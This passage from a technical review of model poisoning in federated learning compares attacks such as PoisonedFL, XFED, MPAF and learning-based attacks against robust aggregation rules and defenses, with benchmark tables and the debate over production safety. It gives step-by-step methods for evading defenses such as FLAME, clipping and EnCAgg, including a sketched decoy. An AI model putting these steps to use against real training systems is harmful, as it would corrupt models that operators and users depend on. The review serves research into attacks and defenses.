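A second version of FMPA aims for a chosen loss of accuracy, which could let a company make a competitor's model slightly worse without anyone noticing. The attacker trains a model with the desired accuracy, then calculates the update that would make the server's average equal that model. With 20 percent malicious clients and a server learning rate of 1, the attacker multiplies the required change by five. The attack was tested with target losses of 2.5, 5 and 10 percent under nine aggregation rules. The actual loss was within 1 percent of the target in 22 of the 27 cases, and the largest miss was 3.3 percent,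 under Divide-and-Conquer.

### Keeping one direction for the whole of training

FMPA chooses a new harmful direction in every round, so successive shifts may offset each other. PoisonedFL, the 2024 attack by Xie and colleagues, uses the same direction in every round. The attacker sets this direction beforehand by drawing a vector $s$ with a random +1 or −1 for every parameter. The attack relies on the observation that a model loses accuracy if it moves far enough in a random direction.

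An attack can move a parameter much further if it pushes in the same direction every round. Suppose it shifts the parameter by 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds. If the direction never changes, the shifts add up to 100. If it reverses at random in 10 percent of rounds, the typical total is only about 9.5, and at 40 percent it is about 3.9. Directed deviation exceeded the 40 percent rate late in training, and Xie and colleagues measured more than 35 percent throughout training for MPAF, an earlier attack with fake clients. This calculation counts only the distance moved. Directed deviation also does harm by opposing the current gradient, which a random direction does not do.

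The attack needs no training data and no knowledge of the honest updates or the rule. In each round it takes three steps:

1. It estimates the honest clients' updates from past global models and its own past malicious updates. This estimate determines the relative size of the shift for each parameter.
2. It checks whether the model has been moving in direction $s$. If the attack had no effect, about half of the parameters would have moved that way by chance. With 10,000 independent parameters, chance alone would produce more than 51 percent agreement only about 2 percent of the time.
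3. If the test finds no such movement, the attacker concludes that the server has been filtering out its updates and lowers the scaling factor $\gamma$. It then multiplies the relative sizes by $\gamma$ and by the signs in $s$, and sends the result.

Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL defeated eight defenses on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. In most cases it raised the error rate more than earlier attacks, even when those attacks had access to every honest update. In the rest, PoisonedFL and some earlier attacks both reduced the model to random guessing.

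Their explanation that existing attacks cancel themselves out over time fits directed deviation and MPAF, but not A Little Is Enough. Özfatura and colleagues measured that attack's shifts and found them almost parallel from one round to the next. Something else must put it at a disadvantage, perhaps the size of its shift.

A server could also detect the attacker by its fixed direction. Xie and colleagues designed a defense that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs over many rounds. They then defeated it by reversing a small, newly chosen share of the signs each round, which weakened the attack only slightly. If the attacker reverses 10 percent of the signs, the average push on each parameter falls by only 20 percent. The reversals do not cancel the attack because every round starts from the same $s$. A server could still average each client's updates over many rounds, which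 would reduce honest noise much more than this constant push.

### Customized attacks on newer defenses

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, fit attacks to five defenses that are newer than most of the rules discussed earlier. Despite the title, the attack learns only one number, the scaling factor $\gamma$. It uses nearly the same search as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and the printed algorithm has the same error in its step size. The framework satisfies each defense's check as follows:

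- **FLAME** shortens updates that are longer than the median length, then groups updates by angle and keeps the largest group. The attacker limits the malicious update's length and turns it towards an honest average until its angle to every honest update is no larger than the widest angle between two honest ones.
- **Minimum-diameter averaging with momentum** keeps the $n-m$ momentum vectors that lie closest together. The attacker moves its vectors towards the honest average until they are no further from the honest ones than those can be from each other.
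- **FLDetector** predicts each client's next update from its last one and from the change in the global model, and removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. The attacker ignores the prediction and simply stays within the distances between honest updates, which gave malicious and honest clients similar scores.
- **Centered clipping** limits how far each update can pull the result. The attacker adds as large a shift against the signs of an honest update as it can while keeping the total length within $\tau$.
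- **Centered clipping with bucketing** first averages random groups of clients, so that unusual honest data have less effect. The attacker sends the same updates as before, because averaging updates that are within the limit cannot produce one that exceeds it.

The attacks on the two clipping rules are untargeted. Against the other three defences, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors. On CIFAR-10, with 20 percent of clients malicious, the backdoors worked on about 80 percent of trigger images, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. This shows that malicious updates can get past these three defences, but it doesn't show that an untargeted attack would do serious damage.

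The clipping experiments also tested a simpler rule than the one Karimireddy and colleagues proposed. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the server clips ordinary gradients around zero, without client momentum or a reference point from the previous round. The table gives accuracy in percent when ten of the 50 clients are malicious and the attacker has full knowledge. "Matched" means that the attacker respects the server's limit $\tau$, and "oversized" means that it assumes a limit of 1,000.

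| Data | Server's $\tau$ | No attack | Matched | Oversized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 81 | 79 | 77 |
| | 1 | 84 | 73 | 75 |
| | 10 | 84 | 40 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| | 1 | 40 | 32 | 9 |
| | 10 | 66 | 11 | 13 |

The oversized attack often does more damage than the matched one even though the server clips it, which suggests that an attacker does not need to avoid clipping. A matched update still contains a complete honest update, which partly helps training. In an oversized update, the harmful shift is so large that clipping shrinks the honest part to almost nothing. A small $\tau$ protects the model on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it stops the model from learning even without an attacker.

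With bucketing and $\tau = 10$, accuracy on the non-iid FEMNIST data fell from 92 to 9 percent under the matched attack. The number of buckets made little difference.

### Defenses against attackers that change their behaviour

The newest defences are designed for attackers who vary their behaviour. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider malicious clients that choose each round whether to attack or behave honestly. Such clients can build trust between attacks, and the number of malicious updates changes from round to round. A server that always removes a fixed number of updates would therefore discard too many in some rounds and too few in others.

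EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and reduces each update to its two coordinates along them.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients in this two-dimensional picture and chooses one of them as a radius.
3. It groups updates that have enough neighbours within the radius and identifies the honest group with the help of the known clients. It discards the other groups but keeps isolated updates for a second look.
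4. A small neural network generates artificial points at the edge of the honest group. After recalculating the two directions, the server groups the updates again, and the artificial points can connect isolated honest clients to the main group.
5. It averages the original updates of the real clients in that group.

Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed the other defences they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of malicious clients. In their threat model, however, the attackers do not know the aggregation rule, so the claim covers attackers who change their behaviour but not those who fit their updates to EnCAgg. The 2025 tests of RandEigen also did not cover attackers who fit their updates to that defence.

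An attacker who knew EnCAgg could probably adapt the decoy that defeated Divide-and-Conquer. Two malicious clients would send very long updates as decoys, in two perpendicular directions, so that the server examines those two directions. The other malicious clients would shift their updates in a third direction, which hardly shows in the server's two-dimensional projection. Each decoy would be isolated, and EnCAgg keeps isolated updates after the first grouping, so the decoys would also determine the directions for the second. The server would then discard the decoys but include the other malicious updates in its average.

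The paper's own analysis allows for this. It limits the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one to

$$r^2 + 2(n-1)(d-2)\,\lambda_2 ,$$

where $r$ is the largest distance the server accepts in two dimensions and $\lambda_2$ is the variance along the second direction. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the second term is about 200 million times $\lambda_2$, and the attacker can increase $\lambda_2$ by moving the decoys further out. A limit on the length of updates would restrict this attack, but the steps of EnCAgg do not include one.

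## Attacks with less knowledge and less coordination

Few real attackers could see every honest update. Some cannot coordinate their malicious clients, and some have no training data. In most published tests, attack impact falls by only a few points when the attacker cannot see the honest updates, with Krum as the main exception. Malicious clients that never communicate can do about as much damage as coordinated ones. Fake clients without data can ruin a model trained with plain mean aggregation, but their success against robust rules varies widely.

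### What each kind of knowledge is worth

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran their attacks with all four combinations of knowledge. The table averages the attack impact, in percentage points, over the five setups of their main experiments. For attackers who don't know the rule, it uses the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum in each setup.

| Rule | Knows rule, sees updates | Knows rule only | Sees updates only | Neither |
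|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 37.6 | 31.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Bulyan | 35.2 | 31.1 | 33.9 | 31.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| Median | 24.2 | 21.3 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 34.4 | 31.0 | 26.3 | 23.8 |

When an attacker who knows the aggregation rule can no longer see the honest updates, its impact falls by 11 points on Krum and by 1 to 6 points on the other rules. The drop is larger for Krum because attacking it requires a precise $\gamma$. The other rules combine many updates, and even a fully informed attacker cannot remove the good influence of the honest ones. For adaptive federated averaging, hiding the rule from the attacker reduces the impact more than hiding the honest updates does.

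Krum's results vary widely around their average. With AlexNet and on Purchase, hiding the honest updates from the attacker reduced the tailored attack's impact by only half a point. The larger drop with AlexNet, from 43.1 to 30.2 points, came only when the attacker also did not know the aggregation rule. This is probably because the direction such an attacker uses on CIFAR-10 works poorly against Krum.

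The last two columns overstate the attacker's impact because they use the better of the two attacks, and an attacker that doesn't know the rule can't tell which one that is. If an attacker with neither kind of knowledge always used Min-Max, the average impact on Krum would be 17.3 points instead of 30.1. If it always used Min-Sum, the average impact on adaptive federated averaging would be 14.9 points instead of 23.8.

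Extra knowledge sometimes seems to hurt the attacker. On Purchase, Min-Max lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 16.9 points with full knowledge and 26.8 with partial knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reversals to chance, since the starting model and the data split differ between training runs. That explanation is less convincing here because Min-Sum's impact also rose with less knowledge, from 5.4 to 14.6 points. Either way, the reversals show only that the attacks did not make the best use of the extra information.

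Knowing the honest clients' updates helps an attacker on Krum more when few clients take part in each round. When the server used 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, hiding those updates from the attacker cut the tailored attack's impact on Krum with AlexNet from 34.0 to 15.8 points. On average, only two of the 10 clients are malicious, and if only those two compute honest updates, the attacker has very little information for estimating the rest.

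### Wrong guesses in directed deviation

Fang and colleagues found a different pattern. Averaged over their five combinations of data and model, partial knowledge reduced the impact of directed deviation by 3.8 points for Krum, 5.8 for the median and 8.2 for the trimmed mean. The attack on Krum probably weakened so little because its halving search often stops well below the largest accepted shift, so it makes little use of exact knowledge of that limit.

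Against the trimmed mean, the attack with less knowledge probably weakens mostly because the attacker guesses the wrong direction for some parameters. The exact size of the malicious values hardly matters as long as they lie beyond the honest ones. In the MNIST test, the attacker guessed 76 percent of the directions correctly and pushed the other 24 percent of the parameters in a direction that helped training. If all pushes count equally, the net effect is 52 percent of what perfect guesses would achieve. The measured impact fell by a similar proportion, from 17 points to 8.

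Guessing 76 percent of the signs correctly is also less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker's 20 clients would have supplied a fifth of the models that the server combined. Even if all the updates were pure noise, the average over those 20 clients would have the same sign as the average over all 100 for about 65 percent of the parameters.

### Why a small sample of clients is often enough

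With iid data, the updates from the attacker's clients are a random sample of all clients' updates. If the noise in one parameter has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $m$ updates is typically off by $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With 20 malicious clients, the error is about $0.22\sigma$, and the estimate of $\sigma$ is off by about 16 percent. These errors depend on how many clients the attacker controls, not on the size of the system, so they are the same whether there are 80 other clients or a million.

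Non-iid data add an error that larger batches cannot remove. If the attacker's phones belong to people with similar handwriting, their average update reflects that handwriting in every round. The attacker's sample of updates also tends to miss the extremes that determine how far Min-Max and Min-Sum can shift an update. An attacker that controls 20 of 100 clients has the update farthest from the mean only 20 percent of the time, and the two farthest only about 4 percent of the time. This hardly matters with iid data, because in a large model all the distances are nearly equal, but with non-iid data the attacker will often shift its update less than it could.

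The 2021 results fit this explanation. For the five rules other than Krum, hiding the honest updates from the attacker reduced the tailored attack's impact by an average of 2.4 points on the iid tasks and 8.0 on FEMNIST. For Krum, the averages were 6.9 and 27.1. FEMNIST is also the only one of these tasks where the server samples clients, so non-iid data may not be the only cause of the larger reductions there.

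When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made MNIST and Purchase increasingly non-iid, the impact of every partial-knowledge attack rose. The wider spread of honest updates helped the attackers more than their poorer estimates hurt them.

### Malicious clients that never communicate

Even a partial-knowledge attacker usually pools the updates of all its clients and has them send the same vector. An attacker with 200,000 phones would have to stay in contact with all of them every round. Firewalls might detect the traffic, and losing the control server would end the attack. *XFED* therefore examines "non-collusive" attacks, in which malicious clients exchange no information while they create their updates. They share only a goal and a program, which could arrive as malware in an app.

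In each round, every malicious client does the following:

1. It trains on its own data as the protocol asks, which gives it an honest model.
2. For each parameter, it takes the last eight changes in the global model and computes their median. It also computes the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the changes from that median.
3. It adds four times the deviation to the median. The length of the resulting vector, over all parameters, is the scaling factor $\gamma$.
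4. It shifts its honest model by $\gamma$ along the inverse unit vector and sends the result.

Suppose a parameter's recent changes were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The median is 0.02 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so this parameter contributes $0.02 + 4 \times 0.01 = 0.06$. The large change of 0.10 has no more effect than a change of 0.03 would. A second version of the attack uses the inverse sign, but it was weaker in most tests. A client that sees only one update cannot use the inverse standard deviation.

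Changes in the global model give only a rough estimate of the spread of honest updates, because averaging removes much of the noise. If independent noise dominates and the server averages 100 honest clients, the formula gives a shift only about 0.27 times as long as the noise in one honest update, which is small enough to hide easily. The attack's impact also depends on the multiplier. On MNIST with FLAME, the clustering defense described earlier, the impact was 79 points with a multiplier of 4, 34 with 0 and 2 with 100.

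A shift this small does serious harm only if the malicious clients push in the same direction. Judging by the formulas, they do so because the attack applies the inverse unit vector to each client's whole model rather than to its change in that round. If the formulas are taken literally, this moves every parameter towards zero in proportion to its size. All clients start the round from the same global model, so their directions nearly coincide without any communication. These directions also change little from one round to the next.

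### How uncoordinated attacks compare with coordinated ones

*XFED* tests attacks on six datasets in eight setups, with 20 percent malicious clients. It measures accuracy over the last tenth of training rather than in the best round, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The table gives attack impact on MNIST in percentage points. The coordinated attackers had partial knowledge, and the directed deviation attack also used the server's aggregation rule.

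| Rule or defense | XFED | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Directed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 85.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 13.5 | – |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 12.7 | – |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 14.9 | – |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 35.2 | 16.1 | – |
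| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | – |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 | – |

The eight setups give 24 comparisons under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The uncoordinated attack beat both Min-Max and Min-Sum in 18 of them, but at least one coordinated attack, usually directed deviation, did more damage in 15. The margin was less than three points in 11 of those 15. The claim in *XFED* that its attack outperforms the existing ones is too strong for these three rules, although coming close without coordination is still notable.

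Some of the comparisons are unreliable. On Fashion-MNIST, the paper lists the same impacts for two different networks, to two decimal places, for each of Min-Max, directed deviation and A Little Is Enough under the plain mean, the median and Multi-Krum. At least one network's set of results is probably a copying error.

Under Multi-Krum, malicious clients that work alone lose the scoring advantage of sending identical vectors, because their updates are about as far from one another as honest updates are.

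The uncoordinated attack is far stronger than Min-Max and Min-Sum against the newer defenses. Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed discard whole updates that look unusual, then average the rest. Their losses on MNIST are almost the same as the plain mean's, which would be expected if they accepted nearly all the malicious updates. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, which works well against identical vectors but less well against clients that each start from their own data.

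FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from clean examples, lost 1.8 to 8.8 points across the eight setups. Its protection depends on those examples being representative. On Purchase, when the share of clean examples from a single class rose from 10 to 90 percent, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9 to 60.2 percent and the attack's impact rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points.

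The tests did not include a spectral filter, which could search for the direction that the malicious clients share. By the earlier estimate, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, such a filter can detect shifts longer than about 0.25 times the honest noise. The estimated shift of 0.27 is close to that limit.

### Fake clients without training data

Taking over real devices is expensive, whereas one computer can run many emulated phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, examine an attacker who registers such fake clients and has nothing but the global models that the server sends them. It has no training data from which to compute a reference update. Instead, the attacker chooses a bad model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

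$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, one million by default. In this system the server adds the combined update to the model, so the attack pulls the model towards $w'$.

Cao and Gong compared this with two simpler attacks. In one, the fake clients send new random noise each round. In the other, they send the reverse of the global model's last change, greatly enlarged. They suspect both are weak against robust rules because the fake updates from successive rounds cancel out. The second attack can even undo its own damage. If it succeeds in one round, the model's last change is harmful, so reversing that change in the next round helps training, a problem that a fixed target avoids.

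Under the plain mean, such a large $\lambda$ makes the model overshoot $w'$. In the MNIST setup with ten fake clients and 1,000 genuine ones, the distance to $w'$ would grow about 98-fold each round if the honest updates were zero. Under the trimmed mean or the median, the fake values lie outside the range of the honest ones, so only their direction matters, and each parameter moves towards its target as far as the rule allows. This fits the finding that increasing $\lambda$ beyond about 1 made little difference under the trimmed mean.

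The experiments used 1,000 genuine clients, and the server knew how many fake ones there were. With the plain mean, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three datasets. On Purchase with the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients, or 9 percent of the total, lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the two simpler attacks lowered it by at most 4. With 250 fake clients, or 20 percent, accuracy fell by 49 points. The share of clients the server sampled each round had little effect.

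Limiting the length of updates only partly countered the attack. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, accuracy under attack reached at most 68 percent, compared with 85 percent without an attack or a limit. A stricter limit weakened the attack further but also shortened updates from honest clients, which made the model less accurate.

The attack was much weaker against robust rules in later tests. In the eight setups of *XFED*, with 20 percent fake clients, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 24.2 points under the trimmed mean and by 0.4 to 16.6 points under Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum can easily reject updates this long. PoisonedFL, the fixed-direction attack described earlier, also needs no data but uses feedback from the global models. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes CHAMP, a backdoor attack that also uses feedback. The attacker checks each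 new global model for signs that the server accepted its last update, then gives more weight in its training loss either to the backdoor or to camouflage.

Attackers cannot use fake clients in every system. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that large applications such as Google's Gboard keyboard have protections against them, while systems built on third-party software may not. Researchers typically assume that an attacker controls less than 1 percent of clients by compromising real devices, or more than 10 percent by adding fake ones.

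Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attack that uses both compromised devices and fake clients. The attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The fake clients use these images to compute realistic updates, from which the attacker builds a tailored attack. The researchers report that a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, led to more damaging updates than an older type of generator. Because the generator learns only from the compromised devices, an attacker facing non-iid data would still know little about clients whose data differ from the data on those devices.

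## How well the experiments support the claim that robust rules fail

Papers often say that a robust rule "fails" when an attack contradicts the theorem behind the rule, stops the model from learning, or reduces its accuracy somewhat. These outcomes have very different consequences for someone who runs a server.

### Three meanings of failure

None of the attacks described so far contradicts a correct theorem, but they show that the theorems guarantee too little. Inner product manipulation succeeds when honest updates vary too much for Krum's proof to apply. Directed deviation stays within the error that the trimmed-mean theorem allows, and the decoy against Divide-and-Conquer violates an assumption about malicious updates.

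The other two kinds of failure can be counted. The main tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, with 20 percent malicious clients, covered six older rules in five setups. Taking the most damaging full-knowledge attack in each of the 30 cases gives this result:

- In five cases, accuracy falls to 10.5 percent or less. These are Krum on Purchase and on both CIFAR-10 networks, and Multi-Krum and adaptive federated averaging on FEMNIST.
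- In 21 cases, the model loses between 11.6 and 53 points but still learns something.
- In four cases, it loses less than 10 points. Three of these are on MNIST.

The claim that most robust rules fail is well supported if failure means a serious loss of accuracy on at least one standard dataset, since all six rules lose more than 30 points on CIFAR-10. If failure means a nearly useless model, only three of the six fail, each on only some datasets. HIDRA adds two spectral filters to these three.

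### Malicious share, uneven data and client sampling

The damage depends heavily on the share of clients the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied this share from 5 to 24 percent on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, using attackers with partial knowledge, and found that their attacks did more damage under every rule as it grew. Krum was by far the most fragile rule. The tailored attack ruined it at 5 percent, and on Purchase even Min-Sum reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing at 10 percent.

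The earlier calculation for normally distributed values shows why the other rules need more attackers. It gives the largest shift, in standard deviations, that any attacker can cause in one parameter in one round with 100 clients.

| Malicious share | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 24% | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Increasing the share of clients the attacker controls from 1 to 20 percent multiplies the possible shift of the trimmed mean by about 15. A result at 20 percent is therefore weak evidence about a system where the attacker controls only 1 percent.

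Uneven data also help the attacker. Under Multi-Krum and the median, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks gained a larger lead over older ones as the degree of non-iid data rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, when clients sent single gradients on MNIST, Min-Max lowered average accuracy across the defenses by 9.7 points with iid data and by 66.1 points with non-iid data.

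More uneven data may not always make attacks more damaging. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the lengths of honest clients' models diverged during local training, as an indirect sign of an attacker's strength. On Fashion-MNIST, this divergence was greatest at a middle level of unevenness. They suggest that attackers who copy honest gradients may become less effective when the data are extremely uneven, but they inferred this from the divergence, not from the models' accuracy.

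Sampling only a few clients per round seems to protect the model because some rounds then include hardly any malicious clients. When the server used 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the tailored attack's impact, averaged over the six rules, fell from 43.3 to 26.8 points with AlexNet and from 41.4 to 15.5 with VGG11. But if 20 percent of a million phones are malicious and the server samples 50, almost every round will include malicious phones. On FEMNIST, where the server also sampled clients, Min-Max still ruined the model trained with Multi-Krum.

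The models in these tests were also small. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's networks for MNIST and Purchase have about 400,000 and 700,000 parameters. Later studies used ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, which are still tiny by current standards. The worst-case bounds for most rules grow with the number of parameters, but this does not imply that larger models lose more accuracy, and these experiments cannot settle whether they do.

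### The case that production systems are safe

A billion people have installed Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25 percent of its clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that attack research no longer reflected such systems. Two of the four authors had designed the 2021 attacks, and the other two worked at Google.

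Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker controls at most about 0.01 percent of clients for model poisoning, and at most 0.1 percent for data poisoning, which does not require breaking into the device's software. Their argument is partly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software, rent a network of infected devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone able to do all this could earn more from bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10 percent or more of clients, but could probably control the server too.

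They tested plain averaging and three robust rules: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding. Under norm-bounding, the server scales any update longer than a fixed limit down to that limit, then averages the updates. They used the older attacks and a new one they designed, which trains the model to increase its loss and then scales the resulting update to suit the server's rule. Clients trained for several passes over non-iid data. The table shows their reported accuracy, in percent, for plain averaging.

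| Data | Clients (sampled per round) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's FEMNIST figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives an impact of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, while the results section gives about 5 and 2.

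With the three robust rules, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point at these shares of malicious clients. Even with 1 percent malicious clients, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent malicious clients, to see whether small shifts would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than 5 points. They conclude that simple defenses that need little computation are enough, and that the more computationally demanding rules may be unnecessary. At 10 percent malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm-bounding did.

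### How far the counter-case reaches

The evidence for plain averaging is weaker than it looks. When 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, a sample of 50 includes one in only 0.5 percent of rounds, or about two or three times in the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test. There is a 92 percent chance that this happens at least once. According to the paper, a single malicious update is then enough to ruin the model and stop further learning. But the reported accuracy is the best from any round, so a model that learned well before the first attack still counts as accurate. The result therefore applies to an operator who notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier model.

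Larger rounds would make this worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that production systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. With the same share of malicious clients, about 39 percent of rounds that size would include at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that sampling more clients strengthens model poisoning against plain averaging. They saw no such effect for the robust rules, but they tested this with 1 percent malicious clients, a level at which those rules lost almost nothing.

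The case for norm-bounding is much stronger. If one client in 10,000 is malicious and no update can exceed the norm limit, the attacker can move the average by only about a ten-thousandth of that limit per round. This agrees with the small shifts in the table for the trimmed mean and the median. The 2021 and 2022 results are compatible because the same kinds of attack do great damage when 20 percent of clients are malicious but very little when 1 percent or fewer are.

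The cost argument depends on the size of the system. In a federation of 1,000 phones, 20 percent is 200 devices, which would cost about $5,000 at the price quoted for Gboard. In the cross-silo setting, one compromised hospital out of 50 is already 2 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues call model poisoning impractical there because the institutions are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. They tested only data poisoning among 50 institutions, and found no effect even on plain averaging. Their view that model poisoning is impractical between institutions therefore rests on a judgment about motives and security, which training experiments can't test.

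Later papers respond mainly by proposing cheaper ways to control a large share of clients. MPAF and PoisonedFL use fake clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude by assuming that the operator blocks fake accounts. *XFED* instead relies on malware that acts independently on each phone, and cites the Android malware campaigns Triada and Joker as evidence that this can happen. This answers the objection about coordination, but the 2022 argument was mostly about the cost of infecting devices and keeping control of them. The experiments in *XFED* use 20 percent malicious clients, so they do not challenge the finding that robust rules hold up when 0.01 or 0.1 percent of clients are malicious.

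### What an independent benchmark found

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own attack or defense. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 15 attacks, eight of them model poisoning attacks, against 17 defenses in one code base. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each dataset had four settings, which combined iid or non-iid data with clients sending either single gradients or the result of several training steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for each dataset, averaged over the defenses and the four settings. Sign flipping sends an honest update with its sign reversed, and the mimic attack copies one honest client.

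| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Directed deviation (Krum version) | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 |

Random noise is among the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all 17 defenses. This seems to contradict the case for optimized attacks, but much of it is explained by which defenses the average includes. Some were designed against backdoors, and crude, oversized updates can easily disrupt others. An operator would choose one of the better defenses, and the average does not show which attack does the most damage to those.

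The experiments did not reproduce earlier results for the attack A Little Is Enough. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, whereas Baruch and colleagues had measured drops of 17 to 39 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the small shift that the attack's formula produces, and conclude that attackers must tune the shift by hand. The original experiments did use much larger shifts than the formula gives.

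The ranking of Min-Max, Min-Sum and directed deviation also changed. In the 2021 tests, directed deviation was usually weaker than the better of the other two, but on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, it left accuracy 15 points lower than either did. Longer local training explains part of the gap. When clients took several steps per round, Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about one point, in line with the objection by Zheng and colleagues. But longer local training did not protect the models on non-iid MNIST, where Min-Max still lowered average accuracy from 91.4 to 35.2 percent.

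The next table shows accuracy, in percent, under selected defenses when clients sent single gradients. Each figure is an average over the model poisoning attacks.

| Rule or defense | MNIST, iid | MNIST, non-iid | CIFAR-10, iid | CIFAR-10, non-iid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| Bulyan | 69.8 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 43.3 |
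| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Norm-bounding | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

Several defenses work well on iid data. On non-iid data, only FLTrust works well on both datasets, and it needs clean examples that resemble the clients' data. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan do worse than plain averaging in both non-iid columns. Norm-bounding does better there than all three and the trimmed mean, which supports the 2022 argument for simple defenses.

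These figures are averages over ready-made attacks. Only directed deviation uses knowledge of an aggregation rule, and the benchmark always ran the version built for Krum. None of the attacks was tailored to FLTrust, FLAME or Divide-and-Conquer, so their good scores show that they resist existing attacks but don't measure what an attacker who studied them could do. For instance, the benchmark did not include the decoy that should defeat Divide-and-Conquer.

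### Choosing among rules, and attacking the choice

If each rule has its own weakness, a server might do better by switching between them. Yue and colleagues built a hybrid defense in which the server applies six defenses to the same updates in each round: Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, centered clipping, Divide-and-Conquer and SignGuard, which groups updates by the signs of their values. The server then tests the six resulting models on 100 labelled examples and keeps the best one.

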